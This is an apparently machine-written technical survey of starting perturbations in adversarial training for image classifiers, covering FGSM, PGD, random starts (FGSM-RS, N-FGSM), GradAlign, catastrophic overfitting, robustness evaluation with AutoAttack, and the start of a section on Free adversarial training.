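# Starting perturbations in adversarial training: random starts, reuse from earlier batches and epochs, and momentum

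## How adversarial training uses a starting perturbation

Adversarial training is a way to defend a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make the model misclassify them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) credit an earlier paper by Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples. They changed a network's label for a photograph by altering each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. With a larger change to images of handwritten digits, they raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. When they trained the same kind of network on altered digits as well as clean ones, the error rate under that attack fell to 17.9%.

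For each batch of images in adversarial training, an attack searches for a harmful change to every image, and the optimiser then updates the model's weights using the changed images. The search can start from the unaltered image, from the image with a little random noise added, or from the image with a change left over from earlier in the run. The starting perturbation is the change already present when the search begins.

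### The objective and two ways to attack it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as one min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The perturbation δ is the change added to x, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, in this case every δ that changes no coordinate of x by more than the perturbation limit ε. E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255.

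Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out, so every practical method approximates it. The cheapest approximation is Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction in which each pixel raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the signs and pushes every pixel to the limit. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, this would be the best possible attack, and for logistic regression it is. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of length α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

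δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y)), −ε, ε )

Clipping sets any coordinate that exceeds the limit to the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2/255.

A made-up image with two pixels shows how the two attacks part ways. Count perturbations in units of 1/255, set the limit at 8, and suppose first that a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) raises the loss by 2δ₁ + δ₂. The gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so FGSM goes to (8, 8), the loss rises by 24, and no allowed perturbation does better. Now bend the surface:

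rise in loss = 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.4 δ₁δ₂

At the unaltered image the gradient is still (2, 1), and FGSM still goes to (8, 8). But the rise in loss there is 16 + 8 − 25.6 = −1.6, so the model's loss is slightly lower on the attacked image than on the original. The maximum rise is 33.6, at (8, −8), so FGSM moved the second pixel in the wrong direction.

PGD with seven steps of size 2 begins just as badly, moving to (2, 2) and then (4, 4). The gradient at (4, 4) is (0.4, −0.6), so the perturbation to the second pixel starts to decrease. The remaining steps go through (6, 2) and (8, 0) and end at (8, −6), where the loss has risen by 29.2.

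### Where the start enters

Both attacks above began at zero. To begin single-step training elsewhere, add a starting perturbation η:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε )

The start appears twice in this formula, as the point where the attack measures the gradient and as part of the finished perturbation. The results for three starts on the bent surface are as follows.

| Starting perturbation | One step of 8 ends at | Rise in loss | Seven steps of 2 end at | Rise in loss |
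|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (8, 8) | −1.6 | (8, −6) | 29.2 |
| (1, 1) | (8, 8) | −1.6 | (8, −8) | 33.6 |
| (5, 1) | (8, −7) | 31.4 | (8, −8) | 33.6 |

The starting perturbation hardly matters when the attack takes seven steps, because later gradients correct a bad start. A one-step attack has no later gradient, so the start determines whether the example is useless or nearly optimal. Starting at (1, 1) does no better than starting at (0, 0), so a non-zero start isn't enough by itself.

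Real networks behave in much the same way under long attacks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The end points were far apart, so a different start still gives the model a different example to learn from, but the example is about equally strong.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) give the clearest evidence that the starting perturbation matters in single-step training. They trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers with FGSM steps of full length ε, one starting from zero and the other from uniform random noise. Under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts, the first classified 0.00% of test images correctly and the second 44.01%.

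### Why anyone settles for one step

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because each attack step needs its own gradient. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, from image to loss, and a backward pass, from the loss back to the pixels or the weights. Ordinary training needs one such pair of passes per batch. An attack with N steps adds N pairs before the weight update, for a total of N + 1. FGSM therefore needs two pairs per batch, seven-step PGD needs eight, and PGD-10 needs eleven.

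Measured times follow the count fairly well. Wong and colleagues report 25.36 seconds per epoch (one pass over the training set) for FGSM training and 104.94 for seven-step PGD, a ratio of 4.1, close to the 4 expected from the count. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares methods on common code, reports 1,996 seconds for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and 6,954 with PGD.

Starting from random noise requires no extra forward or backward passes. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, training took 12.37 minutes with a zero start and 12.33 minutes with a random start. Computing a good start with an extra gradient requires another forward and backward pass, which cancels much of the saving in computation.

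### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training is prone to a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through a run, the model's accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to near zero, while the model still resists the single-step attack it trains against.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, trained models on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs and tracked how often the adversarial examples made during training fooled the current model. For FGSM from a zero start, that rate dropped sharply at about epoch 20, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero at the same time. Random starts delayed the collapse until between epochs 70 and 74. Under Andriushchenko and Flammarion's analysis, shorter perturbations would explain the delay. Two-step PGD did not collapse during the 110 epochs.

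The fall is abrupt. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM run it came around epoch 23: accuracy under PGD went from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training with three random seeds and got a collapse at epochs 19 to 21 each time. Saving the model every 25 batches, Pan found the drop to be 75 batches wide, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy meanwhile rose, from 73% to 80% between two checkpoints 100 batches apart. Someone watching only clean accuracy and the training attack would conclude that the run had improved. (Pan's own explanation is a drift of the weights in a direction that barely changes the training loss.)

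The problem in the two-pixel example also occurs around each image. FGSM is reliable only while the gradient stays about the same throughout the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how similar it stays using gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the limit, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. During the collapse, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

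Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined the resulting surface by attacking a collapsed model with FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at the smaller step of 2/255. They think the model has learned to classify examples correctly at the distance where training examples land, but not between there and the clean image. Examples with a lower loss than the clean image, like the −1.6 above, also become more common once a model has collapsed.

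### Measuring robustness without being fooled

A collapsed model scores well on the wrong test. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the model classifies correctly. PGD accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a PGD attack, with the number of steps given in the name, as in PGD-10, PGD-20 and PGD-50. An attack with few steps can greatly overstate robustness. In Pan's runs, robust accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the model.

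Even long PGD attacks can flatter a defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step length and the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a model is extremely confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with settings that nobody tunes to the model:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step length;
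- a second version of the same attack, which aims at chosen wrong classes and uses a loss unaffected by the scale of the model's outputs;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classification;
- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models and got a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. The drop for Wong and colleagues' random-start CIFAR-10 model was modest, from 46.06% to 43.21%. AutoAttack accuracy is therefore the fairest single number for comparing starts, though PGD-10 remains useful for monitoring a run because it takes much less computation.

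Results also depend on which checkpoint a paper evaluates. Many papers report both the best checkpoint, meaning the saved weights with the highest PGD accuracy, and the last. For single-step training with random starts, Jia and colleagues report an AutoAttack accuracy of 37.07% at the best checkpoint and 0.00% at the last, while clean accuracy rises from 73.81% to 83.82%. Reporting only the best checkpoint would show the robustness available by stopping in time but leave out the later collapse.

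A gap between the two doesn't always mean catastrophic overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robustness also declines when ordinary multi-step PGD training goes on too long. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under a ten-step attack was 43.2% at its lowest and 51.4% at the end of training. They call this robust overfitting, and it is gradual, whereas catastrophic overfitting is sudden. As evidence that robust and catastrophic overfitting are separate, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that a penalty which prevented catastrophic overfitting still left robustness slightly worse after longer training.

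Picking the best checkpoint on the test images inflates the score, so Pan and Yao hold back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and select by PGD-10 accuracy on those. Under this rule, plain FGSM training still reaches an AutoAttack accuracy of 37.28%, even though it collapsed in all three of Pan's reruns of the same protocol, because the rule selects a checkpoint from before the collapse.

### Two-step PGD as FGSM from a better start

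Two-step PGD did not fail in Jia and colleagues' comparison, and most methods that reuse old perturbations build on that observation. The first step of two-step PGD computes a gradient at the original image and produces a perturbation. The second computes a gradient at the perturbed image and moves again. This second step is FGSM with a starting perturbation that comes from an attack instead of from noise.

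On the bent two-pixel surface, two steps of size 4 move the perturbation from (0, 0) to (4, 4) and then to (8, 0), where the loss has risen by 16. The first step alone would have been a poor attack, with a rise of 5.6, but (4, 4) is a good enough starting point for the second step because the gradient there has the right signs.

Jia and colleagues concluded that an adversarial start keeps the training examples strong, and asked whether one could get such a start without computing an extra gradient. Training produces a perturbation for every image in every epoch and normally discards it. Saving some of these perturbations and starting the next attack from them gives a carried start without additional passes. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) similarly reports that FGSM with a large step collapses more easily from a zero start, and that a start that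 depends on the individual sample can prevent this.

The success of two-step PGD is weaker evidence for carried starts than it appears, for three reasons. First, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD also collapses, though at larger perturbation limits than FGSM. Second, it usually takes shorter steps (ε/2 in their runs), so comparing it with full-length FGSM changes both the start and the step length, which has its own effect on collapse. Third, and most importantly, its second step starts from a perturbation just computed for the same image, in the same position, under the current weights. A perturbation from the previous batch was computed for a different image, and one from the previous epoch was computed for the same image but under older weights. Only experiments can show whether these reused perturbations still point in the right direction.

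Methods that carry over a start from earlier training differ in three ways. First, some carry over a finished perturbation, while others carry over a running average of past gradients and build a perturbation from it. Second, the carried material may come from the same input or a different one, which matters because a perturbation computed for a photograph of a ship may have little effect on a photograph of a frog. Third, the methods differ in how much they store. One batch of perturbations takes almost no storage, while a perturbation for every training image takes as much as a second copy of the dataset. Because of this storage requirement, Jia and colleagues tested only the previous-batch variant on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs.

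## Random starts: FGSM-RS and N-FGSM

Starting from fresh random noise for each image requires no storage, so a method that reuses perturbations from earlier training has to outperform it. Random starts came into use with multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues started PGD at uniformly random points within the perturbation limit. However, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a random start has very little effect on PGD with many steps, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion left it out of their PGD training because it brought no improvement.

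### From R+FGSM to FGSM-RS

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) added a random step before a one-step attack. Training against FGSM can distort the loss close to each image and make the gradient there misleading, so the random step was meant to move the input out of that region before the gradient was computed. The resulting attack, R+FGSM, randomly moves each pixel up or down by ε/2 and then takes an FGSM step of ε/2. It still needs only one gradient, and it was stronger than plain FGSM against every model tested. But models trained on R+FGSM had little robustness to iterative attacks. A year later, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* described models trained with one step from a random start as "quite robust".

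Wong and colleagues came to random starts through Free adversarial training, an earlier method whose attack on each batch begins from the perturbation left by the last one. They saw little reason why a perturbation made for other images should be a good place to start, and guessed that any non-zero start would do. Their method, which later papers call FGSM-RS, treats each batch as follows:

1. Draw a starting perturbation η, with every coordinate uniform in [−ε, ε].
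2. Compute the loss gradient at x + η and add α times its sign to η.
3. Clip every coordinate of the result to [−ε, ε].
4. Update the weights on the perturbed images.

The recommended step is α = 1.25ε, or 10/255 at the usual limit of 8/255. For a pixel with a positive gradient, again in units of 1/255, noise of 3 becomes 13 after the step, and clipping brings it back to 8. Noise of −5 becomes 5. Any noise above −2 puts the pixel at the limit, which happens five times in eight, and the other three in eight end up spread evenly between 2 and 8. Every pixel therefore moves in the direction of its gradient.

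Under R+FGSM the same pixel could end only at 8 or at 0. Wong and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ten random seeds each. Training with R+FGSM averaged 34.58% accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed completely. Replacing its two-valued noise with uniform noise raised the average to 72.92%. Doubling the step size as well raised it to 86.21% and cut the standard deviation to 0.75 points. Doubling the step size without changing the noise did not help.

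On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS with the recommended step reached 83.81% clean accuracy and 46.06% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, after 12.17 minutes of training on a single graphics card. (The "6 minutes" in the paper's abstract refers to a shorter run that aimed for 45%.) Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM-RS is as effective as PGD training, which is true when compared with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for seven-step PGD. But Wong and colleagues also ran seven-step PGD with their own faster settings, which combined half-precision arithmetic with a learning rate that rises and then falls, and it reached 50.69% in 68.8 minutes. FGSM-RS scored 4.6 points lower but took less than a fifth of the time. The faster settings account for much of the reported speedup. With them, PGD reached 45% in 17.49 minutes, while the original PGD code took 4,966 minutes for its full run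 on the same hardware.

Because FGSM is a weak attack, Wong and colleagues checked whether the robustness of models trained with FGSM-RS was an artifact of the test. They used MNIST networks small enough for an exact calculation. At a perturbation limit of 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), 96.8% of test digits were provably safe for the FGSM-RS model and 96.7% for the PGD model.

They also trained an ImageNet classifier in 12.14 hours that reached 43.43% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255. This is weaker support for random starts than it looks, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM doesn't collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255 even without a random start.

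The step size needs care. In Wong and colleagues' sweep on CIFAR-10, robustness rose with the step size up to 10/255 but was zero above 11/255, so the best setting was close to ones that failed. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports that the approach works only at specific step sizes and depends on the network architecture, and that some models ended up with no robustness to gradient-free attacks.

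### Variety or length

Wong and colleagues attributed the failure of zero starts to a lack of variety in the perturbations. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly 8, and R+FGSM moves each by either 8 or 0, so the model never trains on the values in between. When they attacked a collapsed model with PGD, the harmful perturbations tended to lie between those values, whereas perturbations against a model that had not collapsed were mostly near the limit.

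Andriushchenko and Flammarion disputed both the explanation and the proposed fix. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training from a zero start worked up to ε = 6/255. A random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. At 16/255, early stopping gave 22.24% accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

To test the variety explanation, they trained with PGD-10 but pushed each finished perturbation out to a corner of the allowed region, so that every pixel moved by exactly ε, as it does under FGSM. Robustness was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10, averaged over five seeds, so training without values between −ε and ε apparently does no harm when the attack finds good corners. The test is less decisive for a one-step attack, which often finds bad corners, and variety could still help there in some other way.

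Their own explanation is that noise reduces the Euclidean length of the finished perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of squares over all d coordinates. Plain FGSM moves every coordinate by ε, so its squared length is always dε². For FGSM-RS, finding the expected squared length takes a short calculation.

Take one coordinate with a positive gradient. The noise is uniform on [−ε, ε], so after the step the coordinate is at z = η + α, which is uniform between α − ε and α + ε with density 1/(2ε). Clipping then turns every value above ε into ε. For steps up to 2ε, nothing falls below −ε. The average square is the sum of a clipped part and an unclipped part:

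clipped: (1/2ε) ∫ ε² dz, from ε to ε + α, = αε/2

unclipped: (1/2ε) ∫ z² dz, from α − ε to ε, = [ε³ − (α − ε)³]/(6ε) = ε²/3 − αε/2 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

The two αε/2 terms cancel. A negative gradient gives the mirror image and the same average, so adding up all d coordinates gives

E‖δ‖² = d ( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

At the recommended step, α = 1.25ε, the three terms are −0.326, 0.781 and 0.333 times ε², and the total is 0.789dε², about a fifth less than for plain FGSM. The derivation assumes that the noise is still uniform once the sign of the gradient is known. This holds exactly for a linear loss but only approximately for a curved one, where the noise can flip the sign.

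Length tracks collapse well when the formula is compared with the accuracies that Wong and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The third column is the root-mean-square change per pixel, in units of 1/255.

| Start and step | Expected squared length | Change per pixel | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero start, α = 8/255 | 1.000 dε² | 8.0 | 0.00% |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 0.667 dε² | 6.5 | 44.01% |
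| Random start, α = 10/255 | 0.789 dε² | 7.1 | 46.06% |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 1.000 dε² | 8.0 | 0.00% |

In the last row, the step is 2ε, so every pixel lands at the limit whatever the noise was, and the start affects only where the attack measures its gradient. The run still collapsed, so measuring the gradient at a noisy point was not enough to prevent this. The row doesn't separate the effect of the perturbation's length from that of its variety, because a step of 2ε removes both the shortening and the in-between values.

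Andriushchenko and Flammarion separated the effect of the noise from that of the shorter step. They trained with FGSM from a zero start, without noise, using a step of 7/255 to match the average length of FGSM-RS perturbations. The shorter step alone reached 45.35%, close to the 45.60% of FGSM-RS and well above the 36.35% of full-length FGSM. They stopped all three early, so the figures compare the best each method could do before any collapse.

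### Local linearity and the GradAlign penalty

A shorter step helps because FGSM relies on local linearity, meaning that the gradient is constant throughout the allowed region. When the gradient varies, the true change in the loss is the linear prediction plus a curvature term, which grows with the square of the perturbation's length. On the bent two-pixel surface from the previous section, FGSM with a step of 8 lowered the loss by 1.6. A step of 7 in the same wrong direction raises it by 14 + 7 − 19.6 = 1.4, though the attack is still weak.

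Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked this on real networks. They started with perturbations that changed every pixel by ε, then set the change to zero at a growing fraction of the pixels. This shortened the perturbation but kept its largest change at ε. Over 512 test images, the error of the linear prediction depended heavily on the perturbation's length, and it was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones.

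With a shorter step, the model no longer trains on examples at the full limit, and its robustness there falls behind that of PGD training as the limit grows. So they looked for a way to keep the loss locally linear with full-length steps, and first examined how the loss loses its local linearity.

Gradient alignment is high at the start of training. For a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, it provably cannot fall below 0.5 as the network grows wide, and a ResNet-18 started at 0.85. This high initial alignment explains why FGSM training works in its early epochs.

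They then trained a tiny network with four filters and one layer, and it collapsed at around epoch 6. One of the four filters had turned into an edge detector of a kind known for amplifying fine-grained noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the failure to particular filters, so they chose a remedy that acts on the network as a whole. GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss:

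λ · E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ], with η uniform in [−ε, ε]

The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, and λ sets its weight. With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any limit up to 16/255, or at 24/255 or 32/255. However, training is slower because reducing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient (double backpropagation). Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown compared with FGSM, and in 2026 Pan and Yao found nearly the same slowdown compared with FGSM-RS. λ also needs tuning, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised it from 0.2 at 8/255 to 2.0 at 16/255.

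A newer measurement takes less computation and is enough for anyone who only wants a warning. Teymourian and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the gradient at the random start and the gradient at the finished adversarial example. FGSM-RS already computes the first gradient, and the second requires extending the backward pass of the weight update by one layer, to the pixels. In their FGSM run, the cosine similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated.

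### N-FGSM: wider noise and no clipping

If length caused collapse, longer perturbations should make it worse. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, made the perturbations much longer, and the collapse went away. Their method, N-FGSM, is FGSM-RS with two changes. The noise comes from a wider range, and the attack does not clip the result:

δ = η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), with η uniform in [−k, k]

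The defaults are k = 2ε for the noise and α = ε for the step. With ε = 8, the noise on each pixel ranges from −16 to 16, so the total perturbation of a pixel with a positive gradient falls between −8 and 24. Half of the pixels end up perturbed by more than ε, and a quarter are perturbed in the direction opposite to their gradient because the noise was larger than the step.

The reason for these changes is that clipping can undo the gradient step. Suppose the noise were widened but still clipped, and a pixel with a positive gradient drew noise of 12. The step would take it to 20, and clipping would return it to 8. Clipping the noise alone would also have given 8, so the step would have contributed nothing. De Jorge and colleagues measured how much of the step remains in the final perturbation and found that clipping reduces it, leaving training examples closer to plain noise. R+FGSM and FGSM-RS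 limit this effect by keeping the noise small.

De Jorge and colleagues proposed treating the noise as data augmentation instead, like cropping or flipping an image. When researchers attack a flipped image, they don't clip the result back towards the unflipped one. By the same reasoning, the attack should be centred on the noisy image, and the strength of the noise need not depend on the attacker's limit.

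Their experiments at 8/255 show that larger steps need wider noise. Without clipping, noise of range ε/2 was enough for a step of ε, which gave 47.93% accuracy under PGD, but training collapsed with a step of 1.25ε. Widening the noise to ε prevented that collapse and gave 49.68%, but training collapsed again when the step was increased to 1.5ε. Without noise, every large step they tried ended at zero accuracy.

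The expected squared length is easier to work out for N-FGSM because nothing is clipped. The noise contributes k²/3 per coordinate and the step contributes α². Their product averages to zero, given the same assumption about signs as before. With the defaults, the total is (4/3 + 1)dε², or 2.33dε², nearly three times the figure for FGSM-RS. The length explanation also fails if we measure from the noisy image, where the attack takes its gradient, because the step from there has squared length dε², the same as the step in plain FGSM, which collapses. Shortening the perturbation can delay collapse, as the experiment with a step of 7/255 showed, but it can't be the reason N-FGSM works.

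De Jorge and colleagues suspect that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth during training, which would have the same effect as GradAlign without its penalty. They plotted the loss around a test image at the end of training and found it distorted for FGSM and FGSM-RS but close to linear for N-FGSM and GradAlign. They also cite an older theoretical result that links training on noisy inputs to a penalty on steep functions. This evidence is suggestive but not a proof, and they leave a full explanation to later work.

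Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provided some support in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, where they began with GradAlign and removed parts of it. Aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients halved the training time and gave better results. They then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise added to the image.

### Results across perturbation limits

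De Jorge and colleagues trained each method on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, with three seeds at each perturbation limit. They tested each model at the limit used in its training, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The table gives accuracy under that attack.

| Method | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 67.11% | 56.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
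| FGSM-RS | 66.12% | 54.87% | 46.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GradAlign | 67.13% | 56.27% | 48.14% | 40.75% | 34.51% | 26.64% |
| N-FGSM | 67.09% | 56.62% | 48.12% | 41.56% | 36.43% | 27.67% |
| PGD-10 | 68.29% | 58.85% | 51.33% | 45.02% | 39.93% | 32.22% |

At perturbation limits of 4/255 and 6/255, where no method collapses, FGSM-RS is slightly worse than a zero start because its shorter perturbations are weaker. N-FGSM matches GradAlign at the smaller limits and does a little better at the larger ones, with about a third of the computation. Neither is as robust as PGD-10, which N-FGSM trails by 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.6 at 16/255. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, N-FGSM and GradAlign are nearly level, at 44.36% and 44.11%.

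N-FGSM also avoided collapse at 20/255 and 24/255, but its clean accuracy fell to 51.63% and 40.16%, too low for most uses. Under a longer training schedule at 8/255, its robustness peaked at 48.48% and ended at 36.56%. The training curves show the gradual decline of robust overfitting, with no sudden drop. GradAlign needed its weight raised from 0.2 to 0.632 to avoid collapse under the same schedule.

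The wider noise also helps methods that use other penalties. GAT and NuAT, two single-step methods that penalise differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, normally start from two-valued noise and fail at larger limits. At 12/255, GAT averaged 14.93% and NuAT 17.54%. De Jorge and colleagues raised these averages to 38.71% and 38.24% by using N-FGSM's noise instead, and both results are better than N-FGSM alone.

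The default settings do not work everywhere. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the noise had to increase to 3ε at a limit of 12/255. With a wider network, the defaults also failed on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. Increasing the noise to 4ε fixed the training on CIFAR-10, and shortening the step fixed it on SVHN. GradAlign was harder to tune for that network. On SVHN, de Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting for it at limits of 6/255 and above.

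ImageNet results conflict. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM-RS collapse after three epochs while plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues saw the reverse, with 0.08% for plain FGSM, 16.49% for FGSM-RS and 17.12% for N-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs over several seeds, which they say would have taken too much computation, so chance may explain the disagreement. De Jorge and colleagues got N-FGSM's small lead using a step of 4/255 and a learning-rate schedule they found by accident while debugging, though they report that the schedule did not help the other two methods.

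### Training outside the limit

An obvious objection to N-FGSM is that it trains on perturbations of up to 3ε, while the min-max objective uses the worst perturbation within ε. The test is still fair, since every attack on the finished model stays within ε. But the model's robustness may come from the size of the training perturbations, and other methods might gain as much if they were also allowed to exceed ε in training.

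De Jorge and colleagues tried this by training other methods at limits of 12/255 and 16/255 and testing them at 8/255. The robust accuracy of FGSM-RS dropped from 46.08% to zero. GradAlign improved from 48.14% to 50.60% when trained at 12/255, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.90% to 73.29%. N-FGSM had similar results, with a robust accuracy of 50.23% and a clean accuracy of 71.46%. Larger training perturbations can therefore add some robustness to methods that don't collapse, with a large loss of clean accuracy, but they don't help methods that do collapse.

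The extra perturbation size in N-FGSM's standard setting comes from noise, which lowers clean accuracy less than extra size in the gradient's direction, because a random direction changes the loss far less. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 80.58% for N-FGSM, 81.90% for GradAlign, 80.71% for PGD-10 and 84.05% for FGSM-RS. N-FGSM's clean accuracy was thus 3.5 points lower than FGSM-RS's, while its robustness was 2 points higher. PGD-10 loses about as much clean accuracy while staying within the limit, so N-FGSM's loss seems to come more from the usual tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy than from oversized noise.

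The noise also does not provide the robustness by itself, since training on uniform noise without a gradient step helped at very small limits but was ineffective at larger ones. The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters. At 8/255, Gaussian noise of the same variance, which has no maximum size, gave 48.34%, compared with 48.12% for uniform noise.

The objection does apply to how we interpret the training loss. Under FGSM-RS, the attacker could have used every training example, so the training loss is a lower bound on the worst loss within the limit. Under N-FGSM, many of the examples fall outside the limit, so the training loss isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

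### Collapse in work from 2025 and 2026

FGSM-RS can still collapse at the standard limit of 8/255 when training runs long. It did not collapse in the 30-epoch runs described above, but it did in Jia and colleagues' 110-epoch run. In Pan and Yao's 100-epoch benchmark from 2026, the standard deviation of its AutoAttack accuracy across three seeds was 5.33 points, compared with 0.41 for N-FGSM and 0.62 for GradAlign. Because the benchmark selects the best checkpoint of each run, this wide spread suggests that at least one FGSM-RS run failed before reaching good accuracy.

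The steadier scores of N-FGSM and GradAlign are some evidence that neither method collapsed, but not proof. The benchmark uses weight averaging, and the averaged weights can stay robust after the current weights have collapsed. Pan counted 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark's released training curves, without saying which methods they came from. In seven of those runs, the averaged weights did not collapse within the 100 epochs.

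The base method in Pan's experiments moves every pixel up or down at random by ε/2, takes one step of length ε and clips the result. To support the random start, it adds two penalties that keep the outputs on clean and attacked images similar. Two of its four CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed, ending with AutoAttack accuracies of about 7.5% and clean accuracies above 92%.

Recent papers again attribute collapse to a lack of variety in the perturbations, an explanation Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it to the narrow set of directions that a single FGSM step can produce. Teymourian and colleagues blame perturbations whose size and direction vary too little. De Jorge and colleagues multiplied each FGSM-RS perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1, and the collapse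 disappeared at every limit they tested. This result fits the variety explanation, but it fits the length explanation equally well, because the factors also cut the expected squared length to a third.

Some later methods work by varying the step length. Teymourian and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Zhao and colleagues that sets the step for each image according to how closely its noise aligns with the gradient. Teymourian and colleagues' own method, SORA, keeps the uniform random start of FGSM-RS but draws a separate step length for every pixel. It lowers the maximum length when the gradients at the start and at the finished example begin to diverge. They report that SORA consistently prevents collapse across datasets and architectures with the same settings.

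## Starts taken from the previous batch: Free adversarial training and FGSM-BP

The perturbation from the previous batch is the easiest to reuse, because it takes up only one batch's worth of memory and doesn't have to be matched to the image it came from. Free adversarial training introduced this kind of start in 2019, almost as a by-product of its method for saving backward passes. FGSM-BP, from 2022, keeps the reused start and drops the rest of that method.

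### Free training: one backward pass for two updates

Continuing the weight update's backward pass as far as the pixels also gives the gradient that an attack needs, at almost no extra cost. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used this single pass for both purposes. One pass gives only one attack step, however, so they repeat each batch m times in a row:

1. Before training begins, set the perturbation δ to zero.
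2. Take a batch of images and add δ.
3. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
4. Update the weights.
5. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ, and clip the result to [−ε, ε].
6. Go through steps 2 to 5 with the same images until the batch has had m turns, then load the next batch.

They also divide the number of epochs by m, so a run makes as many weight updates as ordinary training, and each update takes about as much compute.

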